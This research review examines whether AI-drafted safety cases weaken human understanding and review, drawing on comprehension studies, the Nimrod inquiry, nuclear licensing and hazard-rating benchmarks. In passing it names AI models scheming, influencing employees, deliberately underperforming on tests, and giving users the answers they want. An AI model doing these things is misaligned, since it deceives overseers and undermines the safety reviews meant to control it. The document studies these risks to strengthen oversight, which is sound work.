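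The closest measurements come from programming. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of code themselves and another with a language model. The participants did not know that their comprehension would be tested. The experimenters then planted errors in the code and asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Only 36% said they understood their own code better. Comprehension fell significantly among people who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task.

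Other programming studies have had mixed results. As Oertel and colleagues report, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had the AI write the code. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with and without AI, but their study had only 21 participants. In a study of 15 people, Qiao and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved performance but not comprehension, and that people who checked its work often understood more.

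How people use the help may therefore matter more than whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help did worse after the experimenters removed it, but how much they had kept reasoning on their own predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked. People who ask for help may also be weaker at puzzles to begin with.

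Two writing studies suggest why supervisors might reason less. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with AI suggestions tended to respond to and adapt them. Some tried to form their own ideas first, but often struggled because the suggestions appeared in the text as they wrote. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults were given an AI-written paragraph to edit until it reflected their view on a political question. They changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. Some paragraphs presumably needed no changes, and a person answering a survey has less reason to be careful than an engineer whose name is on a safety case.

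All these tasks are far smaller than a safety case. Oertel and colleagues asked for a single function at a time, with a modest model, and tested people soon afterwards. A safety case takes months and depends on many more connections between its parts, so engineers who don't build it themselves could lose more understanding. But they also have months to study a draft and catch up.

The programming results also concern authors, whereas an outside assessor has never written the case under review. The risk for an assessor is having nobody who can answer questions about it. If METR asks why a claim holds and the developer's staff know only that it appears in the draft, the review can go no further, however carefully METR has read the text.

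### Two documents that make understanding visible

Bloomfield's remedy is to have people demonstrate their understanding in two documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, one person claims, with evidence, to understand enough of that material to make the decision. Barrett and colleagues developed both for decisions about frontier AI.

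The process starts from an existing safety case, a specific decision and a named person who is accountable for it. Experts turn the case into an Understanding Basis by adding four analyses:

- **Internal coherence:** whether the parts of the argument support one another and survive a search for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might fail.
- **Tethering:** whether the evidence really bears on the claims.
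- **Felicitous falsehoods:** whether the simplifications in the case, which are not literally true, are true enough for this decision.
- **External coherence:** whether the case agrees with other cases and fields, and whether its authors can explain any surprising differences.

The experts also look for what Barrett and colleagues call pathological coherence, where a case is coherent only because its authors left out awkward facts. One of the prompts is directly about framing: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" In the draft about model M, this question would lead the experts to the restriction to one unaided attempt per task.

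The accountable person then has to show that they understand four things, which the method calls objects of understanding: the safety justification, the system in its setting, the decision (including what follows if it is wrong) and the choice of frame, meaning the reasons for facing this decision rather than another. Understanding the choice of frame is a precondition, because someone who understands the other three perfectly may still be answering the wrong question.

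The person must demonstrate five capabilities for each object. The tests below come from the method's trial, which concerned an AI coding agent at a robotics company.

| Capability | What the decision-maker must do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Rebuild the routes to harm with the safety case closed |
| Explain | Give a coherent account in their own words | Write a page for a production-line worker, who must then answer questions correctly |
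| Predict | Say how the case would respond to a change | Say which claims weaken if the number of human overseers halves |
| Challenge | Find flaws and new defeaters | Find two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

A decision-maker may defer to someone else on part of the case, but must understand what that part contributes and give defensible reasons for trusting that person.

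Any remaining gaps go into a register of things the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on it. In the trial, it was acceptable for the decision-maker not to understand the AI model's internal architecture, because only the model's behaviour mattered, but it was not acceptable for them not to understand the claimed performance of the oversight controls. When a gap is unacceptable, the Understanding Basis must be revised, the decision-maker must justify deferring to someone, or the decision must stop. Finally, the decision-maker's understanding is judged sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

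The register could be particularly useful for catching embedded judgements. An assessor who reads that M scored "well below the 50% level of concern" may have no objection to raise. But if asked to list what they do not understand, the same assessor might write that the decision depends on the 50% figure and that they do not know where it comes from, even if they have no alternative to suggest.

### A trial in which nobody took the tests

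Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and from Bloomfield. Their main scenario involved RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The team played domain experts and decision-makers.

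The team began with a published Google DeepMind safety argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). It did not transfer well. The argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of its own systems. "Severe harm" apparently meant harm above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team added controls and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the controls and evidence needed for deployment.

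The team found further gaps by comparing the case with a source outside its own argument, official British guidance on human insiders. It had not considered, for instance, that an AI might influence employees or help a malicious one become more skilled. Siddique worries about this kind of omission.

Another problem was the threshold in the top-level claim, a target probability of 1 in 10,000. The team member who studied the decision recorded not understanding at all how the figure was derived, and noted that the decision depended on it. The case was at fault, since the team itself had listed the target's lack of a derivation as a defeater.

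Barrett and colleagues also report that writing the Personal Understanding Statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis themselves. This supports the remedy but complicates the view behind it, because building the case had not been enough to make them understand it.

The second scenario was the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The team sketched how the method would apply when uncertainty and stakes are both extreme, and concluded that the same structure would work but would have to rely more on theory and indirect evidence.

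The trial's main limitation is that no decision-maker took the tests of understanding the team devised. Each of the four members also dealt with only one object, whereas a real decision-maker would need to understand all four, and the team had not gathered the evidence for RobotCorp's new controls. The trial shows that people can produce these documents and that doing so can improve a case. It does not show whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has only read it. The trial also did not compare a team that wrote its own case with one that started from an AI draft, so it provides no evidence that AI drafting weakens understanding.

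### Can anyone understand a whole safety case?

A sceptic might say that the method replaces one hard judgement with another. Several of the tests rely on self-evaluation or the project group's consensus, which would be weak safeguards in a company that wants to deploy. A confident speaker may explain an argument well without being able to find its flaws. A language model could also write the Personal Understanding Statement, which would recreate the problem the statement is meant to address.

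Tests that use planted errors, closed-book reconstruction or predictions recorded before the answer is known are much harder to fake than a written statement, and even a rough measure can identify somebody who understands almost nothing. Expecting a test may also help. Grinschgl and colleagues, whose work Oertel and colleagues summarise, found that people who offloaded part of a task onto an external aid remembered less in a surprise test, but that this loss almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming. Remembering items is much easier than understanding a safety case, but the result suggests that an executive who expects questions will read a draft differently.

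A more serious objection is that a safety case can be too large for any one person to understand. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The organisation that relies on a case often did not write it, either. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows nuclear operators to contract out safety work, but its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) requires an operator to keep enough expertise of its own to understand its safety case and to specify, supervise and evaluate what contractors produce. ONR calls this being an "intelligent customer", and does not require the operator to gain its understanding by writing the case.

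Writing a safety case does not guarantee that people understand it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a case written as a paperwork exercise is likely to become "shelf-ware". The strong claim that people must write a safety argument to understand it is therefore hard to sustain.

A weaker version of the view is still defensible, because AI drafting can leave parts of a safety case that nobody understands. When engineers divide a large case among themselves or hire a contractor, each part normally has an author who can answer questions about it. Barrett and colleagues describe a chain in which a chief executive defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open what would justify trust along such a chain. If the engineers have accepted an AI draft that they cannot reconstruct, nobody in the chain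 has the understanding on which everyone else relies. The engineers could ask the model to explain its draft, but they would then need to judge the explanation. For each claim on which the decision depends, a developer could guard against this by naming at least one person who can defend the claim without the model's help.

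## The view that AI drafting can leave review as good or better

Comparing AI drafting with a careful engineer who learns a system by writing its safety case sets a high standard, which many human authors have fallen far short of. Supporters of AI drafting can argue that it only has to match ordinary practice, which is often poor. They add that it could save assessors' time and set out arguments in a form that is easier to check. Readers may also be more suspicious of a text when they know a machine wrote it.

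### A human-written case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the wider causes, including the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

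The Review's executive summary describes failures by everyone involved. People assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal fire hazard was in both groups. At handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. The Ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the BAE reports.

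The problems went beyond one aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and tended to give the answer the customer wanted. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave describes the typical result as a fat, glossy document that lulled people into a false sense of security. Much of what critics fear from AI drafts was therefore already common in safety cases written by people.

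Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the safety case format itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects that people can always construct such an argument, even for an unsafe system. People who set out to prove safety will look for evidence that supports it and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

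According to this argument, reviewers are no safeguard because they have the same bias. In a 2014 summary of the argument on an engineering mailing list, Leveson adds that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might submit, and asks whether regulators just accept arguments that sound good. Leveson had put a similar question to a European regulator who relied on probabilistic risk calculations because the systems had become too complex to understand. The regulator could not say how to tell whether the calculations were even reasonable.

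Defenders of safety cases concede part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, though they reject some criticisms because those criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias may be impossible.

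Nimrod is weaker evidence against the safety case format than Leveson suggests. Leveson's slides state that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave lists seven contributing factors, among them design flaws, a history of fuel leaks and cuts in funding, and calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Supporters of AI drafting can still cite the accident, because they need it only to show how bad human drafting and review can be.

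But a poor baseline does not show that AI drafts would improve on it. A developer who asks a model to argue that a system is safe has given it the goal that Leveson worries about. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay on American agencies' use of AI, Ascher (2026) warns that models tend to give users the answers they want to hear and will probably produce weak but plausible arguments on request. Officials under pressure may steer a model towards their preferred conclusion without noticing.

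The instructions can also make a draft more critical. Ascher recommends asking the AI for substantial objections before any conclusion, and giving reviewers the prompts so they can see whether somebody steered the draft. There is no equivalent record of what a consultant thought the customer wanted to hear, so this is an advantage over the Nimrod process, provided the developer keeps the prompts and hands them over.

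AI drafting could support or undermine Haddon-Cave's own remedy. The Review criticised the Ministry's team for having "outsourced its thinking", and recommended that the armed services write shorter cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. A model could help aircrew and maintainers turn what they know into a case without hiring consultants. But an office that never speaks to them could just as easily use a model to produce the same document faster.

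Better drafting would not have fixed everything that went wrong with the Nimrod either. QinetiQ's staff had not opened reports they were meant to review, so they would have missed even obvious flaws. For reviewers like these, a machine that listed every hazard still marked "Open" might have helped more than one that wrote the safety case.

### Whose time a draft saves

Long safety cases exhaust the people who review them. In *LLMs as Judges*, a paper on automating such reviews, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe how reviewers must first carry out "industrial archaeology", finding the argument and its evidence in documents that can run to hundreds of pages. Some reviewers respond by concentrating on presentation and never get to the substance. Authors make the task harder by assuming that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

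AI drafting could improve review considerably by making the argument and evidence easier to find. Suppose an assessor has 100 hours and spends 60 of them locating this material, which leaves 40 to judge it. A well-organised draft that halves the search time leaves 70 hours for judgement. But if a manager cuts the review to 60 hours because the draft is so clear, only 30 hours remain for judgement, 10 fewer than without the draft. Whether the draft helps or harms the review therefore depends on whether the assessor keeps the time it saves.

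The organisation of the draft matters more here than the speed of writing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* attributes much of the difficulty to cases that mix the risk argument, which explains how the design controls each hazard, with confidence arguments, which explain why to trust the evidence. In its example, an insulin pump's risk argument has one branch each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Reasons for trusting the tests go in separate arguments linked to the relevant points. A language model could probably sort an untidy case in this way, and an assessor would then find the main argument sooner.

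According to the same paper, safety cases need a better process more than they need new tools. In its authoring method, engineers stop after each level of the argument to look for reasons the new claims might be false. A model that drafts all the levels at once removes those pauses unless someone puts them back.

Faster writing by itself saves the author's time and may take more of the assessor's. A model can pad a safety case in minutes, a job that took consultants weeks. Ascher argues that an agency should therefore use no more AI text than people can check, and should not use AI where checking the answer takes as much effort as working it out. A lawyer can easily check whether a model has read one judgment correctly, but not whether a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent.

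In the invented draft about model M, a reviewer can check M's score against the log in minutes. To confirm that 60 tasks are enough, the reviewer has to work out what M might do in practice and which tasks would reveal it, which is most of the original analysis. Under Ascher's rule, a developer could therefore let a model report the score but should not let it judge whether the tasks are enough.

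Some regulators have very little spare capacity. In Leveson's 2014 figures for offshore drilling, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A short, clear safety case would have helped an American inspector far more than a Norwegian specialist, but the American would also have been far less likely to catch a bad case.

### Building an argument from stated theories

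A more ambitious proposal would change what assessors review. Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby work on Clarissa, a set of tools that can build all or part of an assurance case from "theories", which are reusable templates for particular kinds of argument. Each theory states how a claim breaks down into smaller claims, why they are sufficient, and what could defeat the argument. One simple theory in Bloomfield's 2025 talk divides the claim that a system meets its requirements into a claim about what the system must do and another about qualities such as reliability.

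Engineers give the tool a top-level claim, a description of the system, the evidence, possible defeaters and the theories they want to use, and automated reasoning assembles the argument. The tool can also point out evidence or components the argument never uses, and generate several versions so engineers can choose the cheapest or the easiest to follow. Assessors concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to this system. Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting", and expects the benefit to grow with the size of the case.

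A theory for model M might hold that a model cannot carry out a class of damaging tasks if three conditions are met:

- The test tasks are representative of that class.
- The testers gave the model as many attempts and as much help as a real user could.
- The score is below a threshold derived from the harm that success would cause.

The draft about M would fail the second condition because M had one unaided attempt at each task, and the third because nobody derived the 50%. Both choices were easy to overlook in the original paragraph, but here the theory requires someone to defend them. This argument for AI drafting addresses embedded judgements more directly than any other.

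Theories also concentrate the risk. If a large case applies one theory in 20 places, a flaw in the theory affects all 20, so an assessor can correct them all at once by finding it or let them all through by missing it. The theory about M would be dangerous if it left out a fourth condition, for example that M was not deliberately underperforming on the tests.

Frontier AI may not yet have theories that deserve this much trust. Anthropic's staff first planned to use three popular arguments for Claude Opus 4, but none proved strong enough alone. A tool that had stored those arguments as theories a year earlier would still have assembled a tidy case from them.

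The tool also needs claims in a formal language, and translation can change their meaning. Bloomfield had a Gemini Pro model turn 285 real claims from safety cases into short logical statements and then back into English. The result matched the original directly for 101 claims and kept the meaning, with minor differences, for another 148. For the remaining 36, about 13%, the meaning changed or part of it disappeared. In one of these, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

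Translating back catches many such losses, but not all. One item in the set was the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb, so the model had to supply one. Bloomfield points out that if the model wrongly wrote that the assessment "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the English version would repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it. The translation would then have added a judgement of sufficiency that no engineer had made.

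These claims kept their original wording, and the model dates from early 2025. Bloomfield expects clearer guidance on writing claims to reduce the errors, and current models would presumably make fewer. Difficulty in translating a claim can also be useful, because it may be a sign that the claim is muddled. But an assessor who reviews only the theories will not see the remaining errors, so somebody still has to compare the formal claims with the originals.

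### Do readers discount machine-written text?

Supporters can also point out that many people distrust machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch a statistical model and a human make forecasts, then choose which to rely on to earn a reward. Those who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People forgave a human's mistakes more readily than the model's. If assessors react the same way, one obvious error in an AI draft could make them suspicious of the rest.

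However, the effect is not consistent. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that members of the public relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on it less than the public did, which made them less accurate. These professionals may be the closer comparison for expert assessors, but they rejected good advice, which is no better than accepting bad advice.

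Both studies used forecasts and estimates, whereas a safety case is a text meant to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, and told them that an AI had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about its author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they judged the message to be.

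Unlike an assessor, who is paid to find flaws, members of the public reading a short message have little reason to search for them. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on a label to make readers careful. A label on a polished draft doesn't give readers anything specific to doubt, as the visible mistakes in the Idaho reactor chapter did.

General distrust would be a crude protection, because a reader who is suspicious but doesn't check rejects sound claims and still accepts most of the unsound ones, like the assessor in the earlier example who rejects findings at random. Suspicion improves review only if it leads the assessor to check the claims. It also depends on the assessor knowing that a machine wrote the text.

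### The case of nuclear licensing

The nuclear industry is putting these arguments into practice. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a joint effort to use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that accompany applications to build and operate reactors. The Department of Energy has claimed the most striking saving so far, a day's work in place of several weeks. Supporters think licensing is slow partly because skilled engineers spend so long reformatting and cross-referencing documents.

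The Department's example fits that description, because engineers had already done the analysis that the tool converted. This makes the time saving believable, but the example gives little evidence of how much time AI could save on a new reactor design, where the analysis is most of the work.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected in 2025 that nuclear licensing is a process, not a set of documents. On this view, the slow part of licensing takes time because people are working out whether the reactor is safe, and a company that generates the documents without doing that work has missed the purpose of licensing. The Nimrod safety case supports her objection, since it met the requirement for a document without making the aircraft safer. But the objection does not apply to every page. Engineers learn little about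 a reactor by moving its cooling data from one template to another, and a company that automated this could spend the weeks it saved on analysis.

Some of the laboratory's own staff have shown why somebody has to do that analysis. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) warn that models' polished answers may convey more confidence than they deserve. They asked an assistant based on GPT-4o, in three slightly different ways, for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors. The answers ranged from 207 to 211 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature. None of them mentioned temperature, although the true figure at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C) is about 125 gigapascals.

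When the researchers asked what mattered most in determining the figure, the assistant immediately named temperature, but it had left this condition out until then, so a reviewer would have had to think to ask. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and its successors may well mention temperature unprompted. For a new reactor, though, the important conditions may not have been written down yet, and the engineers will need time to find them.

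Supporters report savings in writing time. To show that review is as good or better, they would also have to compare how many defects assessors find in AI-drafted and human-drafted applications. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher who took part in the 2014 mailing-list discussion with Leveson, proposed studying which errors reviewers catch, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how far one can "prime" them to believe that a system is safe. A nuclear regulator could study the same questions by testing its own staff on old applications with known defects before it lets faster drafting shorten its reviews.

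## What framings, thresholds and sufficiency judgements AI drafts contain

The arguments for and against AI drafting both depend on what the drafts contain. Critics expect a model to settle questions nobody asked it to, such as which users to consider or how much testing is enough. Researchers have tested only parts of this expectation. On framing, a large study of car hazards shows that models often leave important conditions out of the situations they describe. On thresholds, the study shows that models are poor at rating risks on a scale that a standard defines, but it does not show what values they choose when no standard exists. No published study appears to have measured the sufficiency judgements in AI-drafted safety arguments, and the nearest evidence comes from AI-written research reports.

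### Early tests of AI-written safety arguments

Graydon and Lehman surveyed the field in 2025 and found 14 works on using language models with assurance cases. Seven proposed generating all or part of an argument, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating arguments into a formal language (some proposed more than one use). Only eight described a study of how well the idea worked.

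Four of the works quizzed the model. One group asked it 13 factual questions, such as how many kinds of element a notation for safety arguments has, and set it six small exercises, such as writing a goal with two sub-goals. Six works checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. Others compared models or prompts, again usually by scoring the output against a human version.

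None of this tests judgement. The quiz answers are in manuals freely available online, and a model that uses the notation correctly may still be unable to judge whether 60 test tasks are enough. The reproduction studies used examples published before the models' training ended, so a model may have memorised them. The examples were also small academic ones that lacked much of what certifying a real aircraft requires. Any difference from the published version lowered the model's score, even if it was an improvement.

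Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that models have an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field. They also listed 14 open questions about using models for safety arguments. Several concern judgement, including how this use affects whether people notice counter-evidence, argue to the right depth and look for more evidence when they need it.

Most studies that had models write whole cases gave them a template. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on filling in argument patterns taken from earlier cases. The models could follow the patterns, but they handled some relationships between elements poorly and fell short of human experts. Because a pattern already fixes much of the framing, such studies show little about how a model would frame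 a case without one.

Odu, Belle and Wang came closer to testing that in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. They wrote a safety case for the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, then had GPT-4o write one ten times. For five of the drafts, the prompt simply asked for a safety case. For the other five, it also included a pattern, a worked example from another system, rules for the format and the information about the software that the researchers had gathered for their own case. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match with the human case, the drafts written with this help averaged 0.82 and the others 0.21.

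The score of 0.82 mainly shows that a model can restate choices people have given it. The drafts written without help are more interesting because the model had to choose the hazards, limits and evidence itself. But their score of 0.21 shows only that the model's text was unlike the researchers', and the researchers did not report what the model chose.

The human-written case contains many embedded judgements. It requires predicted positions to be within 0.001 metres of the true ones on average but gives no reason for this limit, which is implausibly strict for predicting where a pedestrian will walk. It assumes that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that obstacles act independently, although drivers react to one another. It also assumes that nobody has detected any erroneous behaviour, so it leaves the log of such behaviour out of the argument.

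Two of the researchers reviewed the first version of this case against nine criteria, such as clarity and well-formedness, and rated it close to the best possible. None of the criteria directly covers whether a threshold or an assumption is justified. A model that copied the one-millimetre limit would also have scored higher for similarity than one that questioned it. Researchers would therefore have to count unexplained choices in both AI and human drafts to show that AI drafts contain more.

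### Telling AI-written cases from human ones

If models wrote safety cases with a recognisable structure of their own, that might be a sign that they also reason about safety differently. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained programs to tell cases written by GPT-4o from cases written by people. They represented each case as a graph, with a node for each claim or piece of evidence and links showing which supports which. They report an F1 score of about 0.94, and their best programs reached 0.98, which corresponds to 70 correct answers out of 72. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that really were AI-written with the share of AI-written cases that the program flagged.)

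These scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 72 test cases, 61 were AI-written, so a program that always answered "AI" would have scored about 0.92. The best programs did better than that, but not necessarily because of structure. They also had the text of every node, and Ikhwantri and Marijan's analysis suggests that they relied on the text more than on the links. The AI-written cases had no links until the researchers used GPT-4o to add them, and the researchers acknowledge that the programs may have detected traces of that step.

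In the full collection, 39 of the 46 human-written cases come from a single drone project and use a different format from the AI-written ones. A program could therefore do well at telling the two groups apart by recognising drones.

Even a cleaner result would be little evidence about the judgements embedded in a draft. In the invented draft about model M, someone could change the level of concern from 50% to 5% without altering the argument's structure. Two engineers could arrange the same sound reasoning in quite different ways. Ikhwantri and Marijan present their method as a way to flag cases for closer human inspection, not as a measure of quality. It might help an assessor who suspects an undisclosed AI draft, but it would first need testing on models other than GPT-4o.

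### Framing: what models leave out of a hazard

Hazard analysis offers better evidence about framing, because engineers have to describe the conditions in which harm could occur. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collects 3,000 hazard records that certified safety engineers produced for real car projects. All of them concern one malfunction, unintended drive force. Each record describes a situation, including the road, weather, speeds and other road users, and gives the engineers' account of what could go wrong. The researchers gave 1,000 of the situations to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked for the same account. Another language model scored the models' accounts against the engineers'. On a sample of 180, its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers.

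The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but their best score for explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation was 0.20. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally performed well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with the lower score. The answers were plausible, but they often left out a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic.

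In one example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h behind another doing 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill road and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. In the model's version, the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The published summary of the situation does not mention a slope, so the model may not have had that information. But the model left out the 33 metres, which it had been given, and added "straight", which is not in the summary. A reviewer could easily miss these small, unrequested framing choices, yet the distance affects whether the driver has time to brake, and therefore how serious the risk is.

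Other framing errors are easier to spot. Graydon and Lehman show a Google search for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems. Google's AI-generated answer interpreted "PES" as personal protective equipment, such as masks and gloves.

Siddique summarises earlier studies of AI hazard analysis, which also found both useful and poor material. Diemert and Weber judged that 64% of a model's responses contained something useful. Qi and colleagues tested four models on a method that systematically asks how a process could deviate from its design, and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions (commands that could cause harm) that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

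The 64% is close to the 65% used in Siddique's model for q_AI, the chance that an AI draft contains a given hazard. But these studies measured what share of the AI's output was good, while q_AI is about the share of real hazards it found. A model could list ten valid hazards and miss a hundred. Wu and colleagues do not measure q_AI either, because people had already chosen the malfunction and the situations. Their study tested whether a model keeps to a given framing, which is easier than choosing a good one.

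Rewriting a draft can also remove part of its framing. In Bloomfield's translation test, a model turned 285 safety claims into short logical statements and altered or lost the meaning of 36 of them. Several of the losses were qualifiers. For example, the model dropped "internal and external" from "internal and external non-nominal conditions", so a reader could no longer tell that the claim was meant to cover abnormal conditions both inside and outside the system. The losses occurred partly because the format allowed only a subject, a verb and an object, and Bloomfield recommends a richer one.

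### Thresholds: applying a scale and choosing one

The car study also tested something close to a threshold. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for the electronics in cars, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity:** how badly it could hurt people.
- **Exposure:** how likely the car is to be in that situation.
- **Controllability:** how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

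A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, D being the strictest, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. A wrong rating can therefore remove safety requirements from the design, much as a lenient threshold can make a dangerous test result look acceptable.

The nine models did badly. Wu and colleagues tested each one with three worked examples, and then again with an added instruction to write out its reasoning before answering. The best of these 18 combinations, GPT-5.5 without the written reasoning, had a macro-F1 score of 0.261 out of 1 on the final safety level. Macro-F1 gives each level equal weight, so a model cannot score well just by guessing the most common one. Accuracy across the combinations ranged from 13% to 53%. A set of simple hand-written rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist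 is involved, beat five of the 18 combinations on the final level and 13 on controllability.

Some errors overstated the danger. In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could probably avoid a collision and chose level B, while the model treated the event as nearly uncontrollable and chose D. Other errors understated the danger. The models rated 14.9% of the events that the engineers had placed at levels A to C as QM, and 41.0% when they had to write out their reasoning. For events at level C, the highest in the collection, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

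This last result matters to anyone who reviews AI drafts, because a rating looks better supported when it comes with reasoning. Here, the ratings with written reasoning contained far more of the errors that an assessor should fear most. If an assessor asks a developer to have the model explain its ratings, the draft may become more persuasive but less reliable. Newer models may not behave like this, and for eight of the nine models, written reasoning did reduce the average error in estimating how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous.

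Siddique argues that safety judgement is hard to benchmark because the right answer depends on context, nobody can confirm that an analysis is complete before the system is in use, and experts legitimately disagree. For example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm might be a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia. But the car study suggests that experts can agree quite well on ratings when the situation is fixed and a standard defines the scale. Two engineers checked each record and agreed about 90% of the time before a senior colleague settled the rest, although checking existing answers makes agreement easier.

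Developers of frontier AI have no comparable standard for most of their thresholds. Assessors have no table for deciding whether model M should cause concern at 50%, 20% or 5%. The car study therefore measures how well models apply a scale, and they might do better or worse at proposing one. Because the study required a rating every time, it also does not show how often a model adds a threshold that nobody requested. Researchers could test this by asking several models for the draft about M without mentioning a level of concern, then recording whether they supply one, what it is and whether they give a reason.

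The study covers a single type of malfunction, and the models were given only three examples and a short instruction. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better. But GPT-5.5 is much newer than GPT-4o, the model used in most studies of AI-written safety cases, so old models cannot fully explain the weakness.

### Sufficiency: when a model decides the evidence is enough

A model can add a sufficiency judgement that nobody intended. In Bloomfield's hypothetical example, a phrase without a verb becomes a statement that something "is adequate" instead of "is performed". Translating the statement back into English would not expose the error, and a person who compared it with the original phrase might miss it too, because the original has no verb that conflicts with the new one.

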